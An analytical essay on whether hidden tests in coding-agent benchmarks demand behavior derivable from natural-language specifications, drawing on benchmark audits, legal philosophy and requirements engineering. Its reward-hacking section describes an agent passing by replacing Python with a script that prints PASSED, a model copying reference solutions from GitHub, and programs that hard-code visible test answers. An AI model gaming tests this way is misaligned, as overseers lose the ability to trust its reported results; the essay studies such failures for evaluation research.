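# Can Intended Behavior Be Derived from an Underspecified Natural-Language Specification?

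## Specifications, hidden tests and the assumption that links them

A programmer usually starts from a description in ordinary language. So does an AI coding agent, a system in which a language model reads a task, edits files and runs commands until it has a finished program. The people who set the task often check the program with automated tests, which feed it an input and compare its output with an expected answer. The agent does not see these tests while it works. When researchers and companies draw conclusions about agents from the results, they assume that a competent reader of the task could have worked out from its description the behavior the tests check for.

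The instruction "Remove duplicates from the list" can be correctly followed in more than one way. Given the list [1, 2, 2, 3], one reader deletes the second 2 and returns [1, 2, 3]. Another treats 2 as a duplicated value, deletes both copies and returns [1, 3]. A test that accepts only one of these outputs will fail one of the readers, and neither can tell from the instruction which output the test requires.

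A very similar case appears in HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. One problem asks for a function that removes every value appearing more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. In *CoMem* (2026), a study of how language models learn from failed attempts, a model's first program returned [1, 2, 3, 4]. Three competing methods also failed the problem, one of them after writing down the correct rule. These are clear errors because the programs break a rule given in the task. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model blur the wording of the same problem to "remove duplicate occurrences", but kept the original tests. A program that keeps the first copy of each number now follows a sensible reading of the text, but it still fails the tests.

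The *specification* is everything the builder receives about the task, including any examples, interfaces and tests. The *intended behavior* is what the author wants the program to do, including wishes the author never wrote down. A specification is *underspecified* if it leaves open a choice that changes behavior that matters to the author or affects the test results, and *ambiguous* if competent readers can take its wording in more than one way. The duplicates instruction is both. Even with clear wording, it would be underspecified if it didn't say whether to change the original list or return a new one and another part of the program depended on that choice. Yang and colleagues count a requirement as ambiguous for coding purposes only if two plausible readings produce different outputs for some input. The duplicates instruction meets this definition because its readings produce different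 outputs for [1, 2, 2, 3], though they agree on [1, 2, 3].

### How a test-graded task is built

Most benchmarks for coding agents follow a format that SWE-bench established. Its makers took reported problems from open-source projects, asked agents to fix them, and graded the fixes with the tests that accompanied the original developers' fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of one of SWE-bench's successors, describes the parts of such a task. The agent receives the project's code from before the change and an instruction with a problem statement, a list of requirements and any new interfaces (the names and arguments of functions that other code will call). The benchmark's makers withhold the *reference solution*, which is the original author's working change, and the *hidden tests*. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after the change,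 while the rest already pass and should continue to. After the agent finishes, a grading program copies the hidden tests into the project, runs them and reads the output.

Before releasing their set, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes every task and that an empty change fails every task. This shows that some program satisfies the tests, but not that a reader of the instruction would write that program, since whoever wrote the reference solution may have known things that the instruction leaves out.

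Some tasks also come with *visible tests*, which the builder can run while working. These are part of the specification. One such test pairing [1, 2, 2, 3] with [1, 3] would settle the duplicates question for a builder who read it.

Tests are hidden because a builder who can see all of them can pass them without solving the problem, for instance by storing the list [1, 2, 2, 3] and returning [1, 3] whenever it appears. Tests cover only a few of the unlimited possible inputs, so passing them is informative only if the builder could not prepare for those particular inputs. The reference solution must also be hidden. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

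People usually take a pass to mean that the program does what the author wanted, and a fail to mean that it does not. Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, point out that this assumes a "perfect specification", one precise enough to fix the right output for everything the tests check. Dan and colleagues turn the same idea into a requirement that a valid task's tests pass every program that does what the instruction asks and fail every other program. A *weak test* breaks this requirement by accepting some wrong solutions, because it checks less than the specification requires. An *overspecified test* breaks it by rejecting some correct solutions, because it demands a detail that the specification leaves open.

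### The derivability assumption

A failing grade is fair to the builder only if every behavior that a hidden test requires either follows from the specification or is something a competent reader can infer from it. This condition can be called the *derivability assumption*. It is narrower than validity because it rules out unfair failures for builders but does not stop bad programs from passing the tests and reaching users. An empty test suite would satisfy it, since it requires nothing.

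How far the assumption holds for a given test depends on the grade of requirement the test enforces. An *entailed requirement* follows from the text of the specification alone. For example, "Remove duplicates from the list" entails that no value appears twice in the output, and the outputs [1, 2, 3] and [1, 3] both comply. In *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, the auditor identifies the clearest cases by quoting a clause that contains the requirement. Some entailed requirements can't be quoted this way because they follow only from two clauses taken together.

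An *inferable requirement* is not stated in the text, but a competent reader can work it out from the text, the existing code and common practice. The instruction doesn't specify an order, but few programmers would answer [3, 1, 2]. If the project already has a function that removes repeated names and keeps the first copy, a new function for numbers should probably do the same. Common practice also supports keeping the first copy. In pandas, a widely used Python library for tabular data, the function that drops duplicate rows keeps the first occurrence by default.

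An *unavailable requirement* is one that no reader could know from the material supplied. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) repeats an example that OpenAI found in a benchmark task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to show type hints in diagrams. The hidden tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a program can draw the diagrams correctly and still fail because it has no function with that name. Such requirements often begin as *incidental behavior*, something the reference solution does that the task does not require. This behavior gets into the tests easily because the test author checks them against that solution and sees nothing wrong.

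The hard disputes are over whether behavior is inferable or unavailable. For the bare instruction to remove duplicates, [1, 2, 3] is the more defensible output, because pandas keeps one copy of each value by default. But pandas also offers an option that drops every copy, presumably because some users want that, and the HumanEval+ tests require this behavior. A reader of Yang and colleagues' blurred version who relied on common practice would fail them. Whether the required behavior is inferable depends on how much background knowledge a "competent reader" is assumed to have, which test results can't settle.

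Dan and colleagues describe a case of this kind from vuls, a security scanner. The instruction told agents to fall back on the name of an application's directory, and two agent set-ups did so, reporting "Sample.app". The hidden test expects "Sample" because the reference solution strips the ending. The agents had done what the instruction asked, although one could argue that an experienced Mac developer would have dropped the ending unprompted. The reviewers repaired the task by adding the missing sentence. Their general rule was that the instruction must state any behavior that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but need not specify how the solution achieves it. This is stricter than the derivability assumption because it doesn't let the instruction leave such behaviors to be inferred. It also makes instructions less like the ones people actually write.

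*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) applies the derivability assumption by asking reviewers whether a competent engineer could learn from the specification all the outward behavior that the hidden tests check, including ordering, exceptions and edge cases, while staying free to design the internals. Three language models had to agree before a specification entered the benchmark. No blind attempt had solved 575 of the accepted specifications, so a requirement can be derivable by this standard and still be very hard to meet. One weakness, which the paper discloses, is that both the writers and the reviewers had seen the hidden tests. Someone who already knows that the answer is [1, 3] will find it easier to read that answer into the sentence. To guard against this in their repairs, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution,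 build the program from the edited instruction.

### Hidden cases and hidden requirements

Tests can legitimately be kept secret. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which audited CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents add separate features to one project, states that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." In its first example, a specification asks for correct handling of all valid JSON, a common text format for data. A valid JSON file that the builder has never seen is a proper hidden test because the builder knew the rule. In its second example, the specification asks for JSON and CSV, but the tests also require YAML, a third format. The tests have then added a requirement that the builder could not infer from the specification.

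The YAML example comes from a real CooperBench task. The specification covers JSON and CSV, but the grading tests also require YAML. In another task, the specification calls for error handling, and the tests require the exact words "Editing failed", which appear nowhere in the task.

An unseen input can also introduce an unseen requirement, which makes the distinction harder to apply than the YAML example suggests. The instruction does not determine the output for [1, 2, 2, 3], even though the list looks like an ordinary hidden case, so whoever writes the expected answer is also choosing a rule. It does determine the output for [4, 7]. The distinction depends on whether the published rule determines the answer, regardless of how ordinary or unusual the input looks.

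Du and colleagues separate *definite defects*, where the tests clearly require something unpublished or contradict the specification, from *ambiguities*, where several behaviors fit the specification but the tests accept only one. The YAML case is a definite defect. One ambiguous task allows colons or hyphens as separators but doesn't say whether a user may mix them, and the tests reject mixtures. The duplicates instruction is also ambiguous. A builder who guesses wrong gets the same grade in either case. Some builders guess right, so a pass doesn't prove that the requirement was derivable. Du and colleagues' own system passed 21 of the 183 pairs of features that the audit set aside as unfair.

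### When a failure counts as misconduct

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used for grading or training while failing to do what the measure stands for. Dan and colleagues show that, under their benchmark's original set-up, an agent could leave the project's code untouched and still earn full marks by replacing the Python program on the machine with a script that prints PASSED. Storing the answers to visible tests is a less extreme form of reward hacking.

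Hidden tests seem a natural way to catch a program that merely stores the visible answers, since it should fail on new inputs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in a different benchmark also named *SpecBench*, measure reward hacking by the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. They justify this measure by stating that their hidden tests add no requirements. The duplicates task shows how much the measure depends on that claim. Suppose the builder can see one test, and the hidden test expects [1, 3].

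| Program | Visible test: [4, 7] gives [4, 7] | Hidden test: [1, 2, 2, 3] gives [1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only values that occur once | Pass | Pass |
| Keeps the first copy of each value | Pass | Fail |
| Returns [4, 7] whatever the input | Pass | Fail |

The honest misreading and the fake program leave identical records.

Reading the failure as a lack of skill does real but limited damage. An unavailable requirement lowers most agents' scores, but comparisons between them may survive roughly intact, and anyone who later finds the defective task can discard it and recompute the average. Yang and colleagues complain that earlier studies could not separate a model's deficiencies from uncertainty in its input, which is a serious problem, but still one of measuring how good a model is. Calling the failure reward hacking is a stronger claim, that the builder pursued the score instead of the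 task. The failure can support that claim only if the builder was in a position to know what the task was, so it is no evidence of reward hacking if the derivability assumption does not hold for that test.

The danger grows as agents get better. Dan and colleagues observe that faulty tasks cause a growing share of agents' remaining failures, and the best system solves 99.4% of the tasks in their repaired set. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks require something unavailable to the agent, which fails all of them and makes genuine errors on 1% of the sound tasks. About five of every six failures would then come from faulty tasks, and an observer who took every failure for reward hacking would be wrong at least that often.

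## The set of behaviors a specification permits

Whether a builder could have known what a hidden test required depends on which programs the specification allowed. The *permitted set* contains every program that meets all the requirements that the specification states or that a competent reader can infer from it. The *accepted set* contains every program that passes the tests. The tests judge all programs correctly only if the two sets are identical.

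A test suite is overspecified if it rejects a program the specification permits, and weak if it accepts a program the specification doesn't permit. One suite can have both faults. Suppose the instruction is "Return each value in the list once, in any order", and the only test expects [3, 1] for the input [3, 1, 3]. The test rejects a program that sorts its output and returns [1, 3], although the instruction permits it. The test also accepts a program that returns [3, 1] whatever the input. Adding tests can only shrink the set of accepted programs, so it can fix weakness but not overspecification. To fix the overspecification here, someone has to delete the test or change it to accept either order.

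Both sets contain infinitely many programs, so a reviewer can't compare them directly and has to look for a program that belongs to only one of them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a method for finding overspecified tests in benchmarks like SWE-bench, builds its scoring guide around this search. The reviewer marks each of the test's requirements as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, the reviewer describes a reasonable correct fix that would violate it, or explains why none exists. One such fix is enough to count the test as overspecified, even if most developers would have made the same choice as the test's author. In one of the guide's examples, a bug report shows the fault through the function `Report.render()`, but the test checks the return value of `Formatter.format_cell()`, so a developer could fix the report elsewhere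 in the code and still fail the test.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) asks language models to fix real bugs and prove the fixes correct. Instead of tests, it uses formal descriptions of correct behavior, which a computer can check a program against. It tried these descriptions on correct programs written differently from the reference, with reordered statements or another algorithm, and on wrong programs, including the original bug and deliberate near misses. A description that rejected a correct program had "over-fitted to one way of writing the answer", and one that accepted a wrong program was too weak. The largest collection held only 62 of infinitely many possible cases, so getting them all right makes a fault in the description less likely but doesn't rule it out.

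### Behavior fixed by the tests, the prompt and the reference

Yao, Wang and colleagues, who developed *TestJack*, describe the same relations through behaviors instead of programs. They write B(X) for the behavior that X pins down, where X can be the tests (T), the prompt (P) or the "ground truth" (G), their name for the reference solution. They assume that the three are nested:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

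The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". The tests check only part of what the prompt requires, and the reference solution does everything the prompt requires and more. The order reverses for sets of programs, because each added behavior is one more condition a program must meet. When the formula holds, any program that behaves exactly like the reference is permitted, and any permitted program is accepted, so the tests may be weak but can't be overspecified.

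The assumption suits Yao and colleagues, who audit programs that have already passed the tests. A passing program is guaranteed to match the task only on B(T), so they look for faults in behavior that the prompt requires but the tests don't check. They found such faults in about a third of the passing programs. They also list three ways the nesting can fail.

The tests check behavior that the prompt does not require, so B(T) is not contained in B(P). In the pylint task, for example, they check a helper function that the prompt does not mention.

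*The prompt requires behavior that the reference solution lacks*, so B(P) is not contained in B(G). Suppose the duplicates prompt adds "report an error if the input is not a list", and the author forgets to write that check. The reference fails any test of this rule, so an author who trusts the reference will discard the test. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method would discard it too. The result is worse if someone generates the expected answers by running the reference, because the tests then treat the author's mistake as correct and reject a solution that follows the prompt.

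*The tests check behavior that the reference solution lacks*, so B(T) is not contained in B(G) and the reference solution fails the tests. Benchmark makers largely rule this out by running the reference solution against the tests before they release a task.

### Satisfiable and derivable

That release check compares the tests with the reference solution and doesn't use the prompt, so it would not detect a problem even if someone deleted the prompt.

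The check proves that the tests are *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one program passes them. Under the derivability assumption, every permitted program passes them. No number of passing examples can prove this, though one permitted program that fails disproves it. The reference is also an unusually poor example to generalize from, because whoever wrote the tests could adjust them until it passed.

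### What the author takes as implied

A reference solution usually does more than the tests check. Yao and colleagues divide this unchecked behavior into stated, implied and incidental parts. A builder must implement what the prompt states and can ignore what is incidental. The implied part is harder because it depends on the reader's background knowledge as well as the text.

They therefore write Bᵢᴬ(P) for the implied behavior that the author intends and Bᵢᴿ(P) for the part of it that a reader can infer. The difference between the two is the gap:

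Δ(P) = Bᵢᴬ(P) \ Bᵢᴿ(P)

The backslash means "without", so Δ(P) is the behavior that the author thinks is implied but the reader cannot infer is required. The reader cannot distinguish it from incidental behavior, so the nesting can hold for the author's reading of a prompt and fail for the agent's. If Bₑ(P) is the explicitly stated behavior, the derivability assumption becomes B(T) ⊆ Bₑ(P) ∪ Bᵢᴿ(P), where ∪ joins two sets. Under this assumption, the tests check only what the prompt states or the reader can infer.

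One of Yao and colleagues' cases comes from Textual, a Python library for building interfaces in a text terminal. The task asks for a log window that keeps the user's place after the user scrolls away from the newest lines, and it introduces a flag called `is_following_end`. The prompt describes what should happen "while auto_scroll is enabled" but never defines `is_following_end`. The flag could mean that the window is showing the end of the log, or that it is doing so with automatic scrolling on. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, and the reference solution uses the second. All 30 audited attempts checked only the window's position. They passed the official tests, which never check the flag with automatic scrolling off, but they all failed an additional test that did. Yao and colleagues blamed the prompt, which one more sentence would have fixed.

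The notation is also limited here because it treats the reader's inferences as a subset of the author's. It allows for a reader who misses something the author meant, but not for one who infers something the author did not mean. The 30 attempts made both errors. A programmer also makes both when relying on pandas to conclude that one copy of each duplicate should stay, when the HumanEval+ author wanted none. Δ(P) includes the missing requirement but not the mistaken one that took its place.

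The behavior a reader can infer also depends on what the reader can look up. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild an existing program that they can run, and a test counts as overspecified only if it checks a detail that the instructions don't state and the agent could not discover during the work. A builder who could run the duplicates reference on [1, 2, 1] would not need a sentence about which copy to keep, so the same hidden test could be fair to that builder but unfair to one who has only the text.

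### Thirty-two ways to remove duplicates

Even if a builder knows that one copy of each value should stay, "Remove duplicates from the list" leaves at least five choices open.

| Choice | One option | The other option | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the output | Keep the original order | Sort the values | [3, 1] stays as it is or becomes [1, 3] |
| Which copy stays | The first | The last | [1, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2] or [2, 1] |
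| Whether 1 equals 1.0 | They are duplicates | They are different | [1, 1.0] shrinks to one item or keeps two |
| Where the result goes | A new list | The same list, changed | Look at the original list afterwards |
| Empty input | Return an empty list | Report an error | Try [] |

Five choices with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The wording permits all of them, though common practice makes some unlikely. For example, few programmers would report an error for an empty list.

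Suppose that a builder matches the author on each choice with probability 0.9, independently of the other choices. The chance of matching on all five, and so passing a complete set of tests, is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the tests checked only the order and the copy, the builder would pass 81% of the time. With a probability of 0.8 for each choice, the chance of matching on all five falls to 33%. More thorough tests are usually better, but extra tests of choices that the specification leaves open will fail more builders who did nothing wrong.

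This calculation treats the five choices as independent, which is unrealistic. A Python programmer may solve the problem with the line `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. It keeps the first copy of each item in the original order, treats 1 and 1.0 as duplicates, makes a new list, and returns an empty list for an empty input. The programmer has made all five choices at once, perhaps without noticing any of them. If the author wrote the same line, the two programs match completely.

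If the five choices may not be independent, the chance that all of them match can be anywhere from 50% to 90% when each matches with probability 0.9. It is 90% if the mismatches always occur together, and 50% if no two ever do, because the five 10% chances of a mismatch then add up. When each choice matches with probability 0.8, the range is 0% to 80%. The figures of 59% and 33% show how quickly small chances of a mismatch can accumulate, but they are poor estimates of how often real builders succeed.

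The choices also affect one another. If the program sorts its output, it doesn't matter which copy of a repeated value it keeps from a list of whole numbers. The HumanEval+ rule keeps no copy of a repeated value, so it removes that choice. Including this rule would add 16 combinations, for a total of 48.

Builders are not independent of each other either. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, studied coding models on problems that researchers had reworded to allow several interpretations, including all 378 problems in the MBPP+ benchmark. They warn of "semantic collapse", in which models settle on a single interpretation. The 30 attempts at the Textual task fit this pattern. If each had chosen between the two meanings by tossing a coin, all 30 would have settled on the window's position about once in a billion tries. Builders can therefore agree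 with one another and still disagree with the author, in which case a test of the disputed behavior would fail them all and make the task look very hard. This task can't show how common such agreement is, because it is one of only two underspecified tasks that Yao and colleagues describe in detail.

### Freedom, silence and cases nobody considered

Adding "any order will do" to the prompt for the duplicates task deliberately enlarges the permitted set, and a test that then requires one order contradicts the specification. If the prompt doesn't mention order, its writer may not care about it, may have thought the answer too obvious to write down, or may never have thought about it, and the text is the same in all three cases.

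*TestSuiteBench* (2026), in which agents write tests from a specification, distinguishes behavior that the specification explicitly leaves open from behavior it doesn't mention. When an agent's test fails on a working program, a reviewing model decides whether the test or the specification is at fault. To blame the test, the model must quote a sentence showing that the test's expectation does not follow from the specification. If no sentence addresses the behavior, it blames the specification for being underspecified. For example, a test that requires a particular order would be at fault if the specification included the phrase "any order will do", but the specification would be at fault if it didn't mention order. The distinction isn't perfectly consistent, since the model is also instructed to blame tests that check "exact incidental values", which specifications seldom mention. Because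 the rule considers only the text, it also can't show whether an author omitted a behavior because any choice was acceptable or because they forgot to specify it.

An author who doesn't care how a detail is settled must still specify it if other code, including the tests, depends on it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observes that it doesn't matter which side of the road a traffic rule prescribes, but it matters very much that drivers can identify one. Similarly, the pylint author may not have cared whether the helper was called `get_annotation` or `find_annotation`, but a test that calls it by name works only if the builder chooses the same name.

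If the author never considered a case, there may be no intention for the builder to recover. Suppose that, for the duplicates task, the author writes a reference solution that loops through the list and copies each new value into a result. Given an empty list, the loop never runs and the program returns an empty list. Someone who generates tests by running the reference solution on many inputs will record [] as the expected answer for [], although nobody decided that it should be.

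A task for the monitoring tool Updo is a less obvious case. After enough successful checks in a row, Updo should announce that a target has recovered, and the announcement includes a counter of consecutive recoveries. The reference solution resets this counter just before creating the announcement, so it shows 0. All seven audited attempts showed 2, the number of successes that had triggered the recovery. Yao and colleagues conclude that the prompt leaves the timing of the reset entirely to the builder. The reference solution's author may have chosen this order on purpose, but if not, the 0 was unintended.

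A hidden intention could still be defined as whatever the author would have said if asked. This works for the empty list, since almost any author would give the same answer. It works less well for the Updo counter, where an author who imagines a user reading the announcement might choose 2, while one who imagines the program preparing for the next failure might choose 0. Asking the author is still useful, but the answer may be a new decision that a builder could not have inferred beforehand.

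### Open texture

Hart had described the same problem for laws. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule-makers have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart traces the difficulty to "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The rule-makers could not foresee every object that might enter the park, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

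Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Waismann asked what people should call a creature that seemed to be a cat but later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. In another example, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes Waismann's distinction between open texture and ordinary vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." People can make "tall" less vague by agreeing on a height above which a man counts as tall, but they can't write a rule for every strange case in advance because they don't know which ones will turn up.

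The word "duplicate" has open texture too. Programming languages include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), that normally counts as unequal to itself. An author thinking of ordinary numbers has probably not decided whether [NaN, NaN] contains a duplicate. The author could add that two values are duplicates whenever the language treats them as equal. That rule would settle the cases of NaN and 1.0, but not what to do when a later user supplies two customer records for the same person with different telephone numbers.

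A specification that includes examples can still permit more than one behavior. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to follow his example. The boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand or put the hat under the seat. Similarly, a visible test showing that [1, 2, 2, 3] becomes [1, 2, 3] doesn't show whether the output should keep the original order or be sorted, because both give the same result. Words can settle that question, but Hart argues that words will also leave some cases unsettled. He adds that people should not want rules that settle every case in advance, because they would be deciding "in the dark" about cases they don't yet understand. An author who tried to specify the behavior for every possible input would have to make many such decisions.

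The legal theorist Lon Fuller objected that Hart relied too much on the meaning of words, even in clear cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to an earlier version of Hart's argument, Fuller asks whether the park rule forbids a working military truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The law's wording applies to the first man but not the second, which is the opposite of what the law seems intended to do. A programmer told to remove duplicates from a list of payments faces the same problem if two customers each paid $20, because deleting one payment would follow the wording of the instruction but defeat its purpose.

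In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) replies that Fuller's example works only because a truck plainly is a vehicle. If the citizens had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. Words therefore have some meaning apart from the purpose of a particular rule. Without it, we couldn't notice a conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose. Both points seem right for specifications. A competent reader uses the purpose of a task to reject absurd readings, such as deleting a real payment, but purpose often can't settle details, such as which copy to keep.

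A common objection to Waismann is that scientific discovery can settle the meaning of words like "gold". If gold is whatever has the same underlying structure as the samples people already call gold, future science can decide the strange cases. Shapiro and Roberts answer that people also classify things for their own purposes, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce even though biologists group them with oranges. Most words in software specifications, such as "duplicate" or "customer", depend on what someone wants to do with the data, so the objection has little force there. Ben-Yami (2025) makes a more relevant criticism in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture*, arguing that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The same distinction applies to specifications, because an agent may be unsure how a rule applies even though the specification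 settles the matter.

Open texture makes a complete specification impossible, but most requirements are still clear. Schauer explains that Hart was arguing against legal scholars who had studied so many difficult court cases that they overestimated how uncertain the law is in everyday life. Disputed benchmark tasks are a similarly skewed sample, because people rarely write about tests with an obvious expected result, such as one that checks that [4, 7] stays [4, 7].

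### Following a rule

A more radical argument casts doubt on even the clear cases. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein described a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops this into an argument about addition. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean *quus*, a function that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the correct answer is 5. The person's past calculations fit both addition and quus because they supplied "only a finite number of examples" (Kripke, quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*).

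Test suites have the same limitation. A program that removes duplicates from lists of fewer than 57 items, and returns an empty list for anything longer, passes every test that uses lists of fewer than 57 items. Tests with longer lists would expose this program, but not one that fails only on lists longer than those tested. A specification made only of visible tests therefore always permits programs that nobody wants, and a written rule excludes many of them. Kripke's sceptic would reply that the words of the rule could also have a strange meaning.

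The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) says that answering the sceptic requires finding a fact that makes "plus" mean addition instead of quus, and showing how that fact justifies the answer 125. Kripke rejects every candidate. A person's tendency to give the sum is not enough, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and because what people would answer is different from what they should answer. A machine built to add is not enough either, since it can malfunction, and whether it has done so depends on what its designer intended. The point about machines also applies to reference solutions, because a reference that defined the intended behavior could never contain a bug.

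Philosophers have answered Kripke's sceptic in several ways. Kripke's own proposal, made on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no fact determines what a speaker means and tries to show that people can still properly talk about meaning. Dispositionalists defend a more careful account of meaning based on what speakers would do. Non-reductionists hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact that needs no explanation in other terms. Some critics add that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, who went on to call the paradox a misunderstanding. Kripke himself called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", and none of these replies makes 5 an acceptable answer to 68 + 57 in an ordinary arithmetic lesson.

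The derivability assumption takes for granted that the author and the builder share a language, and concerns whether a particular text settles a particular choice. Kripke's argument can't help answer that question because it casts equal doubt on every test, including [4, 7], where any competent reader knows the answer, and [1, 2, 2, 3], where readers disagree. A builder whose program returns an empty list for every long input can't defend it by pointing out that all the examples were short.

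## What requirements engineering finds missing from written requirements

Some gaps in a specification exist because the author knew something that mattered and didn't write it down, which is a simpler cause than open texture. Researchers in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system should do, have studied such gaps for decades. The field's most influential account, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, puts the environment, meaning the part of the world in which a system will work, at the center of the subject. Zave later wrote that when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

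### The world and the machine

An elevator passenger wants the car to stop level with the floor. The computer that controls the elevator can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors in the shaft. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the programmed computer the *machine*, and the shaft, motor, doors and passengers its *environment*. The motor switch and the sensor readings belong to both, so Jackson calls them *shared phenomena*.

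A requirement, in this account, is a wish about the environment. Jackson uses "specification" for a description of how the machine should behave at the points where it touches the environment. That is much narrower than everything the builder is told, so *machine specification* is a safer name for it. A machine specification can mention the motor switch but not the passenger's convenience. Facts about the environment have to connect the two:

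E, S ⊢ R

E stands for those facts, S for the machine specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that R can be proved from E and S alone. Zave and Jackson write K, for domain knowledge, instead of E.

In Jackson's elevator example, the sensor at a floor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Suppose R requires the car to stop within half an inch of the floor, and S requires the machine to switch off the motor when the sensor turns on. With a program that satisfies S, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which meets R. If worn brakes let the car coast for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, which violates R. The program still satisfies S, and a test that checks only the motor signals will still pass.

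Zave and Jackson consider requirements work finished when five conditions hold, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. The customer has accepted every requirement, and together the requirements (R) express everything the customer wants from the project. People have checked that the domain knowledge (K) is true. The machine specification (S) doesn't constrain the environment, depend on events the machine has no part in, or refer to the future. There is a proof of R from K and S. Finally, K and S are consistent. Without this last condition, a self-contradictory specification would "prove" every requirement, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic.

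Only the last two conditions are proved. Zave and Jackson say that people check the wishes and the facts informally, so the proof can be correct even when a wish is missing or a fact is false. Jureta objects that all specifications that meet the conditions rank equally. Customers often have preferences as well as demands. For example, they may want the shortest wait that the budget allows, and nobody can tell whether a design is the best available without comparing it with others.

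### When a program follows the text and defeats its purpose

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, works through a car handbrake that should release itself when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't detect this intention, so the engineers substitute a signal it can detect. They assume that drivers press the accelerator when, and only when, they want to set off, that engine speed rises exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that a sensor reports every rise. The programmer receives only the resulting instruction to set `handBrakeCtrl` to "off" whenever `motor.Regime` has the value "up".

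If all the assumptions are true, a program that follows the instruction releases the brake at the right moment. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so on a hot day the brake of a stationary car could release while the driver is sitting still. The program would follow the text exactly but defeat its purpose, because the engineers left out this fact. Van Lamsweerde notes that air conditioning seems totally unrelated to handbrakes, which is why an author might not think to mention it.

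Suppose a hidden test starts the air conditioner and requires the brake to stay on. If engine speed is the only signal the controller receives, no program can pass this test and also release the brake when the driver sets off, because the controller's input is the same in both situations. This holds even though a programmer who knows cars might foresee the problem and infer the requirement. Similarly, Jackson describes an elevator customer who wants a floor request to be cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. The wish is clear, but ordinary elevator equipment doesn't detect which passenger pressed the button. Van Lamsweerde's remedies for the handbrake, such as giving the driver a dedicated button, therefore change the requirements and the interface.

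Mistakes of this kind have contributed to real accidents. An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing in the rain at Warsaw, and van Lamsweerde suggests that its braking logic relied on the false assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. An aquaplaning plane moves without its wheels turning. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. Nobody had written down what "shut" referred to, and Jackson explains that the indicator showed whether current was reaching the electromagnet that worked the valve.

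Jackson's remedy is a *designation*, an informal rule for recognizing what a term refers to. A reader can't be sure whether "mother" includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers, but "genetic mother" excludes both. Designations can't remove open texture, and Jackson concedes that hard cases will always remain. A rule only has to be good enough for the world where the system will operate, and for as long as it operates there.

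The distinction between requirements and machine specifications matters for coding tasks because their instructions often mix the two. "Send each customer one newsletter" is a requirement. "Send one newsletter to each distinct address" is a machine specification, and it achieves the same thing only if every customer has exactly one address and no two customers share an address. Suppose a hidden test expects two newsletters for a married couple at a single address. The test is fair to a builder who received the first sentence but contradicts the second, even though the same author might have written either with the same intention.

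### Tacit knowledge

Authors leave out facts like these partly because leaving things out usually works. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, describe *tacit knowledge*, which people rely on without stating, as a normal part of everyday communication. It spares people from spelling everything out, as long as they share an understanding of what they leave unsaid. A requirement that rests on shared tacit knowledge is therefore inferable. If the builder lacks that knowledge and can't find it in the code or elsewhere, the requirement is unavailable. The builder can't tell from the wording which case applies.

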